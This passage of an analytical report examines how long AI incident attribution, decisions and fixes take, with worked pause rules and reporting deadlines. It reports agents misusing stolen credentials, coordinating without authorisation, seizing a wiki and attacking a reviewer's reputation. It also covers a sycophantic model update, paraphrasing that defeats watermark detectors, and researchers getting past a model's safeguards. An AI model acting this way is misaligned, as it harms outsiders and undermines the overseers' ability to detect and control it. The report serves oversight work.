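### Watermarks and identity numbers

A watermark is a statistical pattern that a provider adds to a model's output so that a detector can later recognise that output. *AI Watermark Evidence Fails Forensic Readiness* (Tamim and Khan, 2026) tested three watermarking methods against US courts' standards for scientific evidence. The detectors missed 70% to 83% of unaltered watermarked texts. After a small language model paraphrased the texts, the detectors also missed nearly all of those they had previously recognised. One method, an open-source version of Google's SynthID, also flagged 5.4% of the paraphrased human texts as AI-generated.

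The miss rates probably exaggerate the problem. Tamim and Khan had only 30 texts per method, used small models and did not test Google's production system. In an earlier study that they cite, SynthID recognised 99.8% of unaltered texts but only 49.8% of moderately paraphrased ones. Detection rates for unaltered text differ widely between the studies, but they fall sharply after rewriting in both.

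A detected watermark also doesn't prove that a particular model produced the text. *VOW* (2026), which describes a watermark that outsiders can verify, treats a positive result as showing only that the text is consistent with the provider's key. Tamim and Khan add that someone could have forged the mark, or that a model trained on watermarked output could have picked it up. Even a genuine mark identifies only the model, not the account that used it, unless the provider gave each customer a different mark.

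*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends giving agents unique, verifiable identifiers, and credentials that expire and that an agent can't pass on. A victim could then find out which agent had acted and on whose authority. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends a separate identifier for each running copy, because several identical agents may be working on one job. In the July attack, which involved about 700 agents, such identifiers would have shown which agent did what.

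These schemes are new, and the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) judged in November 2025 that it was too early to tell whether they would work at scale. They should work best for honest mistakes by agents that operators have registered. The July agents used other people's credentials, so a system that relied on identifiers without checking them against the agents' behaviour would have pointed to the wrong people.

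### Asking what happened as well as who did it

In ordinary cyberattacks, investigators want to know who is responsible. Bollinger and colleagues, in their study of how open sources could reveal a loss of control over AI, argue that the question then becomes what they are looking at. They list four possibilities:

- an AI system pursuing aims that its developers did not intend
- a human intruder who has taken the system over
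- a system working normally under unusual conditions
- a performance that someone has staged for publicity

The same public evidence can fit several of these. One interviewee described an agent that worked on a code-sharing site for 56 hours without a break. A person could not have done this by hand, but could have told the agent to do it. In another case, an agent that had to get its code accepted tried to damage the reputation of the reviewer who had rejected it. The cause could be a misaligned system or a badly written instruction. Analysts also found that many accounts on a social network intended only for AI agents were probably controlled by people.

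An agent's instructions, reasoning and access records would show whether it was misaligned or doing what it was told, but outsiders rarely see them. Bollinger and colleagues recommend that regulators have access to private data such as cloud providers' logs and billing records. Without it, outsiders may establish within hours that AI was involved but still be unable to tell whether the agent was following instructions.

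Investigators who have the logs can still misjudge what happened. OpenAI's on-call staff identified the right test on 27 June, but may have mistaken its agents' behaviour for normal operation. A timeline that recorded only when they identified the test would show fast attribution, so it should also record when they decided what kind of event it was and any later change to that decision.

The study is exploratory, and only three experts assessed its proposed behavioural signs. It appeared less than three weeks before the July attack, and Bollinger and colleagues had no confirmed case to test it against.

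To find the fault, *Auditing Agent Actions through Query-Conditioned Attribution* (2026) suggests asking narrower questions about an agent's earlier interactions. If an agent cancels the wrong booking, an investigator could ask which rule led it to cancel and, separately, where it got the booking number. The answers may be in different parts of the record, so a search for a single main cause could miss one of them.

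### When nobody can show that AI caused the harm

In all the cases so far, everyone agrees on what caused the harm. Psychological harm from using a chatbot is harder to trace because it develops slowly and has many other possible causes. If someone becomes severely depressed after months of conversations, the provider can find the model, the account and every message in its log within minutes, but it can't tell from the log how the person would have fared without the chatbot. People in distress may also talk to chatbots more, so heavy use could be a result of the illness.

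The studies of fingerprints and watermarks described above are about identifying where a text came from, so they don't measure how it affected the reader. Conversations that users post publicly can show, for example, that a chatbot has encouraged a delusion. But people choose which conversations to post, so these conversations can't show how often chatbots encourage delusions or whether this made anyone ill. An individual log can sometimes make a causal link likely, for example if a chatbot told someone to stop taking a medicine and the person did so that day.

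This example uses invented numbers to illustrate a small effect spread across many users. Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users, and 1 in 1,000 of them would have a mental-health crisis each year without it. Suppose also that the chatbot raises this risk by 5%.

```
crises expected without the chatbot     10,000
crises observed                         10,500
extra crises                               500
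chance that a given crisis is extra     500 / 10,500 = 4.8%
```

The chatbot would cause 500 crises a year, but an investigator looking at any single crisis would correctly conclude that the chatbot probably hadn't caused it. The chatbot would have to more than double the risk for a given crisis to be more likely than not its fault.

Counting crises doesn't show whether the chatbot caused them either. Chance variation in a yearly total of 10,000 is about 100, so an excess of 500 would be detectable within months if the provider knew exactly how many crises to expect. But if lonely people were more likely to use the chatbot and also slightly more prone to crises, the total could be just as high without the chatbot harming anyone. Collecting more data of the same kind would not distinguish between the two explanations.

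If a new version of the model caused the harm, an experiment could show it. The provider could give that version to a random half of its users and leave the other half with the old one. After a year, there would be about 5,250 crises in the group with the new version and 5,000 in the other. The difference of 250 is about two and a half times what chance would typically produce, which is suggestive but not overwhelming. Tracing the harm to the model would have taken a year even with 10 million users and complete medical records, and a chatbot provider doesn't have those records. Self-reported mood would give faster results, but it would measure changes in mood rather than crises.

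### A reporting deadline that depends on a causal link

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act, *Reporting of serious incidents* (2024), requires providers of high-risk AI systems to report a serious incident to the authorities immediately after establishing a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. In any event, they must report no later than 15 days after they, or in some cases the organisation using the system, become aware of the incident.

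Under the EU AI Act, the causal link triggers the duty to report immediately, while the 15-day limit runs from when the provider becomes aware of the incident. The Act is less clear about what the provider has to be aware of. It defines a serious incident as one that directly or indirectly leads to certain harms, so a provider could argue that it isn't aware of one until it has reason to think its system was involved. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) reads the Act in roughly this way, with the deadlines starting once the provider knows of a potentially serious incident and has found a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one.

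The difference can be large. In one invented case, a provider learns of a harm 60 days after it began and takes another 90 days to conclude that its system probably contributed.

```
day 0     the harm begins
day 60    the provider learns of the harm
day 75    report due, if awareness of the harm starts the 15 days
day 150   the provider finds a causal link reasonably likely
day 165   latest report, if the 15 days also need a likely link
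```

The phrase "in any event" supports the earlier date, since a time limit that began only after the investigation ended would do little to speed it up. Taylor Wessing also notes that the Act allows an incomplete first report, so a provider can report before it is certain. The European Commission issued draft guidance to clarify the definitions and took comments on it until 7 November 2025.

Even on the stricter reading, the reporting period can start long after the harm begins. If a 15-day limit had applied to the intrusions that Anthropic found on 23 July 2026, a report would have been due by 7 August, between 99 and 128 days after the earliest intrusion. An authority that counted only the days from awareness to report would conclude that a provider reporting by that date had met its deadline.

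In the chatbot illustration, the reporting clock might never start. The chance that the chatbot caused any given crisis is less than 5%, which is hard to call a reasonable likelihood, so the provider could examine all 10,500 crises and report none. A general-purpose chatbot also may not count as high-risk. For the most capable general-purpose models, act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* lists separate deadlines that cover serious harm to mental health, but a provider would still have to connect that harm to its model.

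### Timing a provider's answer

A company or regulator could measure attribution time directly by giving a provider a harmful output or a record of an agent's actions and timing the answer. The testers would produce the material themselves with test accounts, so they would know the right answers. They would submit it through the channel a real victim would use, with only the evidence the victim would have, and record when the provider correctly identified the model, the account and the fault, if there was one. To protect privacy, the provider could give the account's details to an auditor.

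The choice of material determines what the test measures. It should include:

- recent material and some that is 30 and 90 days old, to see whether the logs still exist
- some texts that another model has reworded
- some material from other companies' models, for which the right answer is "not ours"
- some from models on the testers' own computers, which no provider can trace to an account

Testers should report the last group separately, so that a provider isn't blamed for logs that it never had.

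Suppose a provider receives 20 samples from its own service, and the testers wait 30 days. The provider correctly traces eight within four hours and four more on the third day, names the wrong account for two, and doesn't trace the other six. The median time for the 12 it traced correctly is under four hours. This makes the provider look faster than it was, because it took until the third day to trace half of all 20. The full result is 60% traced correctly, 10% traced to the wrong account and 30% not traced within 30 days.

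Twenty samples give only a rough estimate. With six never traced, the true untraced share of similar material could plausibly be anywhere from about 15% to 52%. Several hundred samples would narrow that range but make it harder to keep the test secret from the staff who answer. Wrong answers should be counted separately because they can do more harm than no answer. The provider may ban an innocent customer, and the harm continues while people believe it has stopped.

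## Measuring how long the decision to act takes

Decision time starts when the people in charge have enough information to act, and how much is enough depends on the action. Suspending one account requires little evidence because the provider can restore it an hour later, while withdrawing a model that thousands of businesses use requires more. An incident therefore has a separate decision time for each action, and some begin long before anyone has finished tracing the harm. On the parallel path described earlier, the team ordered containment nine hours before it knew the source.

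The decision stage probably leaves the fewest records of the four. Monitoring software records the time of each alert, and servers log when they shut down, but people usually decide in a call or a chat, and the time is recorded only if somebody notes it. A decision not to act leaves even fewer records, because no shutdown follows it. OpenAI's report, for example, doesn't give the time of the 27 June decision not to stop the run. Companies may also prefer not to record who hesitated and for how long, since a court could later read the note.

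### Escalating, stopping and telling

A company makes at least three decisions after an alert, often through different people. An analyst who cannot explain the alert decides whether to escalate it to someone with the authority to stop the system. That person decides whether to stop the system. Someone else, often a lawyer or an executive, decides whether to tell the people affected.

| Decision | The clock starts when | The clock stops when |
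|---|---|---|
| Escalate | someone has a sign of harm that they cannot explain | a person with authority to stop the system has the facts |
| Stop | that person has enough information to justify a pause | that person gives the order |
| Tell | the company has reason to think the harm has reached outsiders | those outsiders have a warning they can act on |

If an analyst never escalates an alert and managers learn of it a month later, the managers will appear to have taken a month to decide, although they couldn't have decided before they knew about it. To shorten that delay, the company would need to give its analysts clearer rules rather than get its managers to decide faster.

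Telling the people affected can also help contain a harm. The owner of a stolen password can change it, which the company that found the theft usually cannot do. While the harm to victims continues, a delay in telling them lengthens the response as much as a delay in stopping the system.

In its plan for future incidents, OpenAI promises to decide who may pause an activity, isolate systems, notify affected parties and approve a restart. A timeline should list the restart separately. OpenAI resumed its tests on 7 July, and its agents were back on the internet the next day.

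### A rule for stopping before certainty

A team that waits until it is sure an alarm is real lets any real harm grow in the meantime. A team that stops at every alarm loses the use of its system. A simple rule compares the two costs:

```
pause if   p × H  >  c × t

p = the chance that the alarm is real
H = the harm added during the check, if the alarm is real
c = the cost of a pause per hour
t = the length of the check in hours
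```

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an alarm is real, checking it will take four hours, and a real problem would do $2 million of further harm in that time. Pausing costs $50,000 an hour. The expected harm from waiting is 20% of $2 million, or $400,000, and a four-hour pause costs $200,000, so the team should pause.

Dividing the cost of the pause by the possible harm gives the break-even chance, which is 10% here. Two managers who put the chance at 20% and 40% can both support the pause without settling their disagreement, since both figures are well above 10%.

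The break-even chance also makes the start of the decision clock less arbitrary. The clock can start when the facts that the people in charge have put the chance above break-even, because they then have enough information to stop the system. Reviewers still have to judge when that happened, but they can now argue about one number.

When a harm keeps doubling, it also matters how long the check takes. In the next example, the alarm again has a 20% chance of being real. If it is real, the harm has reached $100,000 and doubles every hour.

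| Hour of the check | Harm added if the alarm is real | Expected harm | Cost of pausing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100,000 | $20,000 | $50,000 |
| 2 | $200,000 | $40,000 | $50,000 |
| 3 | $400,000 | $80,000 | $50,000 |
| 4 | $800,000 | $160,000 | $50,000 |

Running the system for all four hours has an expected cost of $300,000, and pausing it at once costs $200,000. Running it for two hours and then pausing it for the other two costs less than either, at $160,000. When a harm keeps doubling, it can therefore make sense to set a time limit on the check and pause the system when the limit expires.

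A time limit can also make sense for a steady harm, because the longer staff fail to explain an alarm away, the more likely it is to be real. Suppose that 5 of every 100 alarms are real, and that staff can clear 85 of the 95 false ones within half an hour. At the start, an alarm has a 5% chance of being real, which is below the 10% break-even point in the first illustration, so staff keep the system running. After half an hour, 15 alarms remain unexplained, and 5 of them are real. The chance that an unexplained alarm is real has risen to 33%, so staff should pause the system even though they have found no new evidence of harm.

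### Where the rule fails

The least reliable number is usually p, the probability that the alert is real. A provider with a long history of alerts can estimate it from the share that turned out to be real, which was one in 112 in the earlier example of a monitor on a million sessions a day. At that rate, the expected harm from running the system during the four-hour check would be about $18,000, and the provider should keep it running.

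A new kind of behaviour has no history from which to estimate the chance of harm. The team can still calculate the break-even chance and ask whether anyone is confident that the true chance is lower. If pausing an internal test costs $1,000 an hour, the break-even chance for a possible $2 million of harm is 0.2%. Few people could honestly claim that confidence about agent behaviour they had never seen, so almost any unexplained alarm justifies stopping a test that is cheap to pause.

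False pauses are a harder problem. A team that pauses whenever the chance reaches 10% will be wrong nine times out of ten at the margin. Ten pauses will cost $2 million and prevent one harm of $2 million, which is break-even by construction, but the staff and customers will remember nine needless stops. They may start to ignore alarms or press for a less sensitive monitor. The rule can include this as an extra cost, F, for each false pause:

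```
pause if   p × H  >  c × t  +  (1 − p) × F
```

In the first illustration, if F is $100,000, the right-hand side comes to $280,000 and the team should still pause. If F is $300,000, it comes to $440,000 and the team should keep the product running. Nobody knows how to measure F, though, and an executive who wants to keep a product running can always suggest a large value.

The rule also works only if whoever pays for the pause counts the whole harm. In July, OpenAI would have paid to stop its tests, while Hugging Face bore much of the damage. A company that counted only a quarter of the $2 million, because the rest fell on others, would weigh an expected harm of $100,000 against a $200,000 pause and carry on.

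Averages are also a poor guide to extreme harms. A 20% chance of losing $2 million and a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing $4 billion have the same expected cost, but most companies could survive only the first. If the added harm could exceed the tolerated limit, the team should pause at much lower odds than the formula gives. A pause can also do serious harm, for example if hospitals depend on the system.

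### OpenAI's 30-minute rule

After the July break-in, OpenAI adopted a time limit of this kind for its own staff. Its rule is that paged teams should pause an activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is a false positive. Teams don't have to estimate a probability or a cost. Without such a rule, teams that are unsure tend to carry on.

Notifying staff has a separate 30-minute target, so an hour could pass between the monitor's finding and the pause even if both targets are met. That hour doesn't include the time the monitor takes to find the activity. Because a paged employee may be asleep or out of reach, OpenAI is working on software that would end an evaluation if nobody responded within a short period.

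The new rule's weak point is that teams can interpret "false positive" differently. On 27 June the monitor correctly reported scanning, but the staff on call may have thought it was normal in a hacking test. One team would call such an alert accurate and pause the run, while another would call it a false positive because it saw no danger. The second team could still let the run continue under the new rule.

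OpenAI intends to narrow that gap by defining in advance which behaviours staff must escalate. Its examples include attempts to get round a boundary, unauthorised coordination between agents and evasion of another company's security controls. The agents' message board in May and June would have counted as unauthorised coordination. For training runs, OpenAI plans to set thresholds that separate problems needing immediate containment from those that can wait until later in the run or until the next one.

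These are expectations and plans. OpenAI has not published how often its teams have paused under the rule or how long they took to do so. Four figures would show whether the rule works: the number of pages, the share that staff cleared within 30 minutes, the share that led to a pause, and the share of pauses that turned out to be justified. If staff cleared 99% of pages within 30 minutes, the monitor might be poor, or staff might be under pressure to clear them.

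### Deadlines for telling others

OpenAI adopted separate targets for public disclosure on 16 September 2026. According to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), any employee may flag a suspected case of misalignment, meaning that a model acted against its goals, instructions or safety limits. The safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks. OpenAI promises to publish a case that is ready for disclosure within six business days (eight to ten calendar days, not counting holidays), and one that needs a minor investigation within 12 (16 to 18 calendar days). Employees who think a case should be public but are overruled can take it to senior leadership.

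The third track, for larger investigations, has no fixed timetable, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*. Fried and Sabin report that it will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties. The cases most likely to have harmed outsiders therefore have no deadline, although OpenAI says it may issue a first notice before it finishes an investigation.

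Neither account makes clear whether the clock starts when an employee flags a case or when the teams assign it a track. The targets limit the whole process only if the clock starts when the case is flagged. Otherwise, a case could wait weeks for a track without missing any target.

OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* came with six reports on behaviour the company had observed "in the last six months". Yet the earliest case dates from October 2025, according to Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach*. If both statements are exact, OpenAI took at least four and a half months to notice that case. The wording may be loose, but an onset date and a detection date for each case would have shown how long detection took.

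Governments have set deadlines too. Providers can voluntarily follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI to help show they comply with the AI Act. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*, the code allows five days for a serious cybersecurity breach and 15 days for serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. Fortune (2026) also reports a two-day limit for the most severe incidents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, allows 15 days for a critical safety incident and 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours, starting when the developer determines that an incident has occurred, according to the governor's office.

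| Rule | What starts the clock | Time allowed | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's targets | Unclear | 6 or 12 business days; no limit for complex cases | The public |
| EU code of practice | The provider becomes aware | 2 to 15 days, depending on severity | The EU's AI Office and national authorities |
| SB 53 | The developer discovers the incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger | California's authorities |
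| RAISE Act | The developer determines that an incident has occurred | 72 hours | New York State |

All the legal deadlines depend on what the developer knows, which outsiders can seldom check. They also start at different points. If a company becomes aware of strange behaviour on Monday but takes three weeks to determine that it was an incident, a 72-hour deadline that starts at determination can expire after a 15-day deadline that starts at awareness.

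These legal deadlines apply to reports to authorities and don't limit how long a company may take to stop a system. A report may come long after the harm has spread. A harm that doubles every three days grows 32-fold in 15 days.

SB 53 could indirectly affect the decision to stop. The law requires major developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them, according to a Fortune (2026) report on a watchdog's complaint against OpenAI. A developer that wrote a 30-minute limit into its framework might be legally bound by it. This would make the limit more credible, but it would also give developers a reason to leave out exact numbers.

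### A stress test of escalation criteria

Deadlines matter only if an incident meets the criteria for reporting it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, drew up eight criteria and applied them to ten incidents. In their study, to escalate means to call for international coordination, a much larger step than an analyst's call to a manager. The assessors ask in order whether:

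1. AI was a cause
2. the incident falls outside the rules' scope, as military uses may
3. it belongs to a short list that needs immediate escalation, such as help with a biological weapon or the theft of a model's weights
4. it shares a root cause with earlier incidents, so that they should be judged together
5. the harm is severe, on a scale of five levels
6. containing it takes more than one country
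7. it does irreversible damage that affects other countries
8. it was a near miss that exposed a weakness elsewhere

| Result | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | The GTG-1002 espionage campaign; Grok's sexualised images; psychological harm from chatbots; a Russian influence campaign; Russian propaganda planted in AI training data |
| Alert other countries | An exposed database at Moltbook, a platform for AI agents; a coding agent's public attack on a person who had rejected its work |
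| Discard | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting systems; an alleged failure to warn the authorities about a violent user |

The criteria worked well for single, severe events with a clear AI cause, such as the espionage campaign. They worked less well for harms made up of many small incidents. Each sexualised image or troubling chatbot conversation fell below the threshold by itself, and the assessors escalated both cases only because the fourth criterion let them add the instances together. Gomez and colleagues find no provision for adding instances together in SB 53, and only an undeveloped reference to harm at scale in the EU AI Act.

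Even after grouping, both cases were hard to score. They reached level 3 in several categories of harm but did not reach level 4, the threshold, in any of them, because the scale has no good measure of distress or lost dignity and no way to add categories together. Gomez and colleagues nonetheless report that both passed on their combined severity. That result seems to depend partly on the assessors' judgement, and other assessors might have put the two cases in a lower category.

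Triggers that require confirmed harm miss a different group of incidents. Under SB 53, according to the study, the theft of a model's weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it leads to death, injury or property damage. The developer would see the theft but probably not what the thieves did next. Gomez and colleagues contrast this with the World Health Organization's rules, under which a country must report any case of smallpox at once. OpenAI's own framework is broader than SB 53 here, because an incident need not cause harm to qualify for disclosure (Hürriyet Daily News, *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency*).

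Numerical thresholds can also be too high. SB 53 defines a catastrophe as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A breach affecting 10,000 people would fall far below that. European banks use lower thresholds, such as 100,000 affected clients or an outage of more than 24 hours, which staff can check during an incident.

The alleged failure to warn involves OpenAI, whose systems reportedly flagged a user's violent conversations before that person carried out a school shooting. The assessors discarded the case because AI had not caused the attack, which is consistent with the criteria. But if the allegation is true, the failure was a decision not to tell anyone, and criteria limited to what AI caused will not record it.

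Some harms have no single moment that calls for a decision. OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of weekly ChatGPT users, or around 500,000 people, show possible signs of psychosis or mania, so an alarm triggered by the existence of such users would always be on. Gomez and colleagues suggest doing what banks do with fraud, which is to track losses against a normal level and escalate when they leave the accepted range. For example, a provider might have to investigate if the share of users showing these signs stayed a fifth above normal for a month (an invented threshold). The time taken to decide could then be measured from that point, without anyone proving what caused a particular person's illness. But this method would miss harm already included in the normal level, and developers hold most of the data needed to set that level.

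Gomez and colleagues wrote the test's criteria, chose its ten incidents and judged the results. The test did not measure how long the judgements took, but it helps to explain a bias in published decision times. If no criterion covers a harm, the timing of the decision never starts, so the harm is left out of the average.

### Three late decisions

Elon Musk's company xAI was slow to decide to stop the misuse of its chatbot, Grok. In early 2026 thousands of users had Grok make sexualised images of real people, including minors, without their consent. Gomez and colleagues cite a peak of about 6,700 images an hour. The press was reporting on the images in the first days of January. xAI then limited image generation to paying subscribers, but did not announce until around the middle of the month that it would block the editing of real people's photographs in this way.

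Detection and attribution took almost no time, because the images appeared in public under Grok's name. Nearly all of the delay of about a week and a half was spent deciding what to do and fixing the problem. At its peak, Grok produced about 160,000 of these images a day. Ten days at that rate would have produced about 1.6 million, although the rate was surely lower for much of that time. More investigation would not have helped, because the harm was certainly real. The only question left was whether switching off one feature would be worse than the harm, and the people in the images had no say in it.

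In the case of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, the slow decision was the decision to tell the government. A Medicare portal was accessed on 18 June 2026, OpenAI knew of it in August, and the Australian government was told on 10 September, 84 days after the access. The exact day in August is missing, so OpenAI could have learned of the access 44 to 74 days after it happened, which leaves between 40 and ten days before the government was told. Under a 15-day limit counted from when OpenAI knew, it would have been on time only if it had learned of the access on 26 August or later.

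The third case concerns how OpenAI classified an incident. In the spring of 2026, its agents took over a dormant German-language wiki and wrote roughly 18,000 posts on it. According to The Next Web, Reuters reported in early September that OpenAI's leadership had known for weeks and had kept the matter hidden while it dealt with the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI said the episode was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. A spokesperson denied that the company's legal team had discouraged an investigation.

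OpenAI has a point about the rules, since a dormant wiki full of posts fits none of the EU code's categories cleanly, as The Next Web observes. On 7 September the European Commission confirmed that it had received a report about the wiki from OpenAI but would not say when, Fortune reported. Outsiders therefore cannot tell whether OpenAI reported the wiki promptly or only after the press had the story.

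### Timing decisions with tabletop exercises

Companies can measure decision times with a tabletop exercise, in which the people who would handle a real incident talk through an invented one while a facilitator gives them information piece by piece. Gomez and colleagues adapted the method for their stress test. They asked what evidence would have been available at each point, then changed one detail to see whether the result changed.

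To time decisions, the facilitator fixes in advance when each piece of information arrives, and an observer notes the time of each decision. The invented record below shows one such exercise.

```
minute 0     alert: an agent is making unusual requests
minute 15    the analyst calls the manager on duty
minute 30    new fact: the agent is using a stranger's password
minute 75    the manager orders the run stopped
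minute 290   the company warns the owner of the password
```

If the alert alone did not justify a pause but the stolen password did, deciding to stop took 45 minutes, from minute 30 to minute 75, and deciding to warn the owner took 260 minutes, from minute 30 to minute 290. A company that timed both decisions from the alert would get 75 and 290 minutes, and would blame its managers for the 30 minutes before they knew enough to act.

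The observers need to agree on the minute at which the team had enough facts to decide. It is better for three people who are not taking part to mark that minute separately, before they see what the team did. If their answers range from minute 15 to minute 40 and the team decided at minute 75, the decision took between 35 and 60 minutes, and the company should report that range.

Repeating the exercise with one change shows what slows people down. For example, the manager might be on a plane, or the pause might take down a product that customers pay for. Some of the alarms should be false, because otherwise participants will learn that stopping is always right, and the exercise will no longer measure how long they take to decide whether to stop. The observer should record unnecessary pauses as well as late ones.

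Real decisions will usually take longer than rehearsed ones. In a rehearsal, participants know something is about to happen, they have cleared their diaries, and no one loses money when they stop an imaginary product. An unannounced exercise on a Saturday night makes participants less prepared, but there is still no money at stake. Rehearsal times are therefore best treated as a lower limit on how long a real decision would take.

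Exercises are better at revealing rules that nobody can apply in a hurry. In *When should an AI incident trigger an international response*, Gomez and Machado cite a trigger in the EU AI Act that depends on whether an incident infringed EU laws protecting fundamental rights. An engineer on call cannot settle that in 30 minutes. Gomez and Machado recommend choosing a measurable substitute in advance, such as the number of people whose private data an agent has opened.

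## Measuring how long the fix takes to work

Remediation is the last of the four stages. Ordering the fix takes only a moment, but the fix then has to reach every server, cloud partner and customer that uses the faulty system, and some may get it two weeks after others.

### The range of fixes

In 2023 O'Brien and colleagues sorted the measures a developer can take after releasing a model into five groups: restricting particular users, limiting how often people use the model, removing features, forbidding certain uses and shutting the model down. A developer can also combine them. In one of their scenarios, a company discovers that people are using its model for political destabilisation and industrial espionage. It lowers each customer's hourly request limit, but exempts emergency services and energy firms that it has approved in advance.

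O'Brien and colleagues grouped the measures by what each one restricts. The table below lists the main fixes roughly by speed, with a documented time where one exists.

| Fix | Documented time | What it stops | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ban an account | Ten days for all the accounts in the GTG-1002 campaign | One user's access, until that user opens another account | The work of any customer banned by mistake |
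| Change the system prompt or a filter | Under a day for a prompt (GPT-4o); at most 18 days for a new filter (Claude Fable 5) | The targeted behaviour, often only in part | Some harmless requests |
| Roll back to an earlier version | About 24 hours (GPT-4o) | Whatever the update introduced | The update's improvements |
| Suspend the model | At most a day (Claude Fable 5) | All use through the provider | Everything that customers do with the model |
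| Retrain the model | None published for these cases | The cause, if developers have found it | Possibly other behaviour |
| Clean up at third parties | About an hour for a malicious package on PyPI; more than six days to reach one hacked organisation | Harm that has left the provider's systems | The victims' services while they rebuild |

Suspending a model can be as fast as rolling it back, because the provider doesn't have to deploy another version. Banning an account takes effect immediately, but the effect may not last. In February 2026 Anthropic accused several Chinese AI companies of using fake accounts to collect Claude's answers and train their own models on them. "When one account is banned, a new one takes its place," Anthropic said, according to The Hacker News (2026), and one network ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. Anthropic also reports that when it released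 a new model during a campaign by one of these companies, MiniMax, the campaign moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A provider should therefore measure how long the campaign's traffic takes to fall, because the number of banned accounts can rise while the traffic stays the same.

Practice since 2023 has added to the framework in three ways. Providers now often start by changing the system prompt, the standing text a model receives before each conversation. They can also send a single blocked request to a weaker model, whereas O'Brien and colleagues imagined moving whole groups of customers to an older one. Agents can act in other organisations' systems, so switching off the model may leave behind stolen passwords and planted software that somebody also has to remove.

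### The rollback of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and the new version turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The dates below come from OpenAI's longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, published on 2 May 2025.

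| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | OpenAI began to release the update |
| Friday 25 April | It finished the release |
| Sunday 27 April | It concluded that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt |
| Monday 28 April | It began a full rollback to the previous version, which took around 24 hours |

Users got some relief within hours of OpenAI reaching its conclusion on Sunday, about three days after the release began. Complete relief came when the full rollback finished around Tuesday 29 April, two days after that conclusion and five days after the release began. Reporting only the few hours or only the five days would misdescribe the response.

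The prompt change was fast because it replaced text and left the model alone. OpenAI writes that the change was meant to reduce much of the harm but doesn't say how much it did, and the total harm depends heavily on that amount. Suppose the new prompt immediately halved a steady harm, and the rollback began 12 hours later and spread evenly over 24 hours. After Sunday night, users would have suffered the equivalent of 12 hours of the full harm, compared with 24 without the prompt change.

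OpenAI took a day to complete the rollback, to keep the service stable and avoid introducing new problems. The rollback also removed the rest of the update, which included work on memory and fresher data. OpenAI could roll back the update without knowing what had caused the sycophancy, and was still investigating on 2 May. Its early assessment was that several changes had combined to weaken the training signal that kept sycophancy in check. One of them rewarded the model for answers that users had marked with a thumbs-up.

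Confirming the fix was harder than making it because OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process. Neither account compares the model before and after the rollback. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, so the earlier version may have had a milder form of the problem. OpenAI has since added a sycophancy test and decided to block launches over bad behaviour even when the numerical results look good. Before this launch, it had overruled some expert testers who felt the model was slightly off.

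### Fixes that reach people at different times

A single fix can have several possible end dates. One of the three bugs that degraded Claude's answers in 2025 was a routing error, and Anthropic deployed a repair for it on 4 September. It finished the rollout to its own service and Google's cloud by 16 September, and to Amazon's by 18 September. Anthropic wrote in its public incident log on 12 September that it had deployed mitigations for every problem and saw no ongoing issues, and it closed the incident on 17 September.

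The rollout therefore took between zero and 14 days. The error had never affected more than 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service, so the last two days probably mattered little. The 12 days on Anthropic's own service could have mattered much more, because the error had affected 16% of requests there in the worst hour. Anthropic's postmortem doesn't give the daily share of misrouted requests after 4 September, data that would show when most users got relief.

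Some fixes also depend on what customers do. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes three changes that made its coding agent worse in the spring of 2026.

| Change to Claude Code | Introduced | Undone | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March | 7 April | 34 days |
| A bug that repeatedly discarded the model's earlier reasoning | 26 March | 10 April | 15 days |
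| An instruction to write briefly | 16 April | 20 April | 4 days |

These intervals include detection, tracing and deciding, so they are upper limits on remediation time. After users complained about the first change, Anthropic added notices and an easier way to restore the old setting, but most users kept the new default. Restoring the old default for everyone worked. Anthropic shipped the bug fix in a numbered version of Claude Code, and a fix shipped that way helps customers only once they are running that version.

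Anthropic has promised a waiting period and then a more gradual release for changes that might make the model less capable. That should limit the damage from a bad change. Applying the same caution to repairs would slow them down, so a company that does this needs a separate, faster route for emergencies.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and withdrew it three days later. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the US government had learned of a report by Amazon researchers who got past the model's safeguards and used it to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw. On 12 June the government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. A US official confirmed that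 the Commerce Department had sent the order, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

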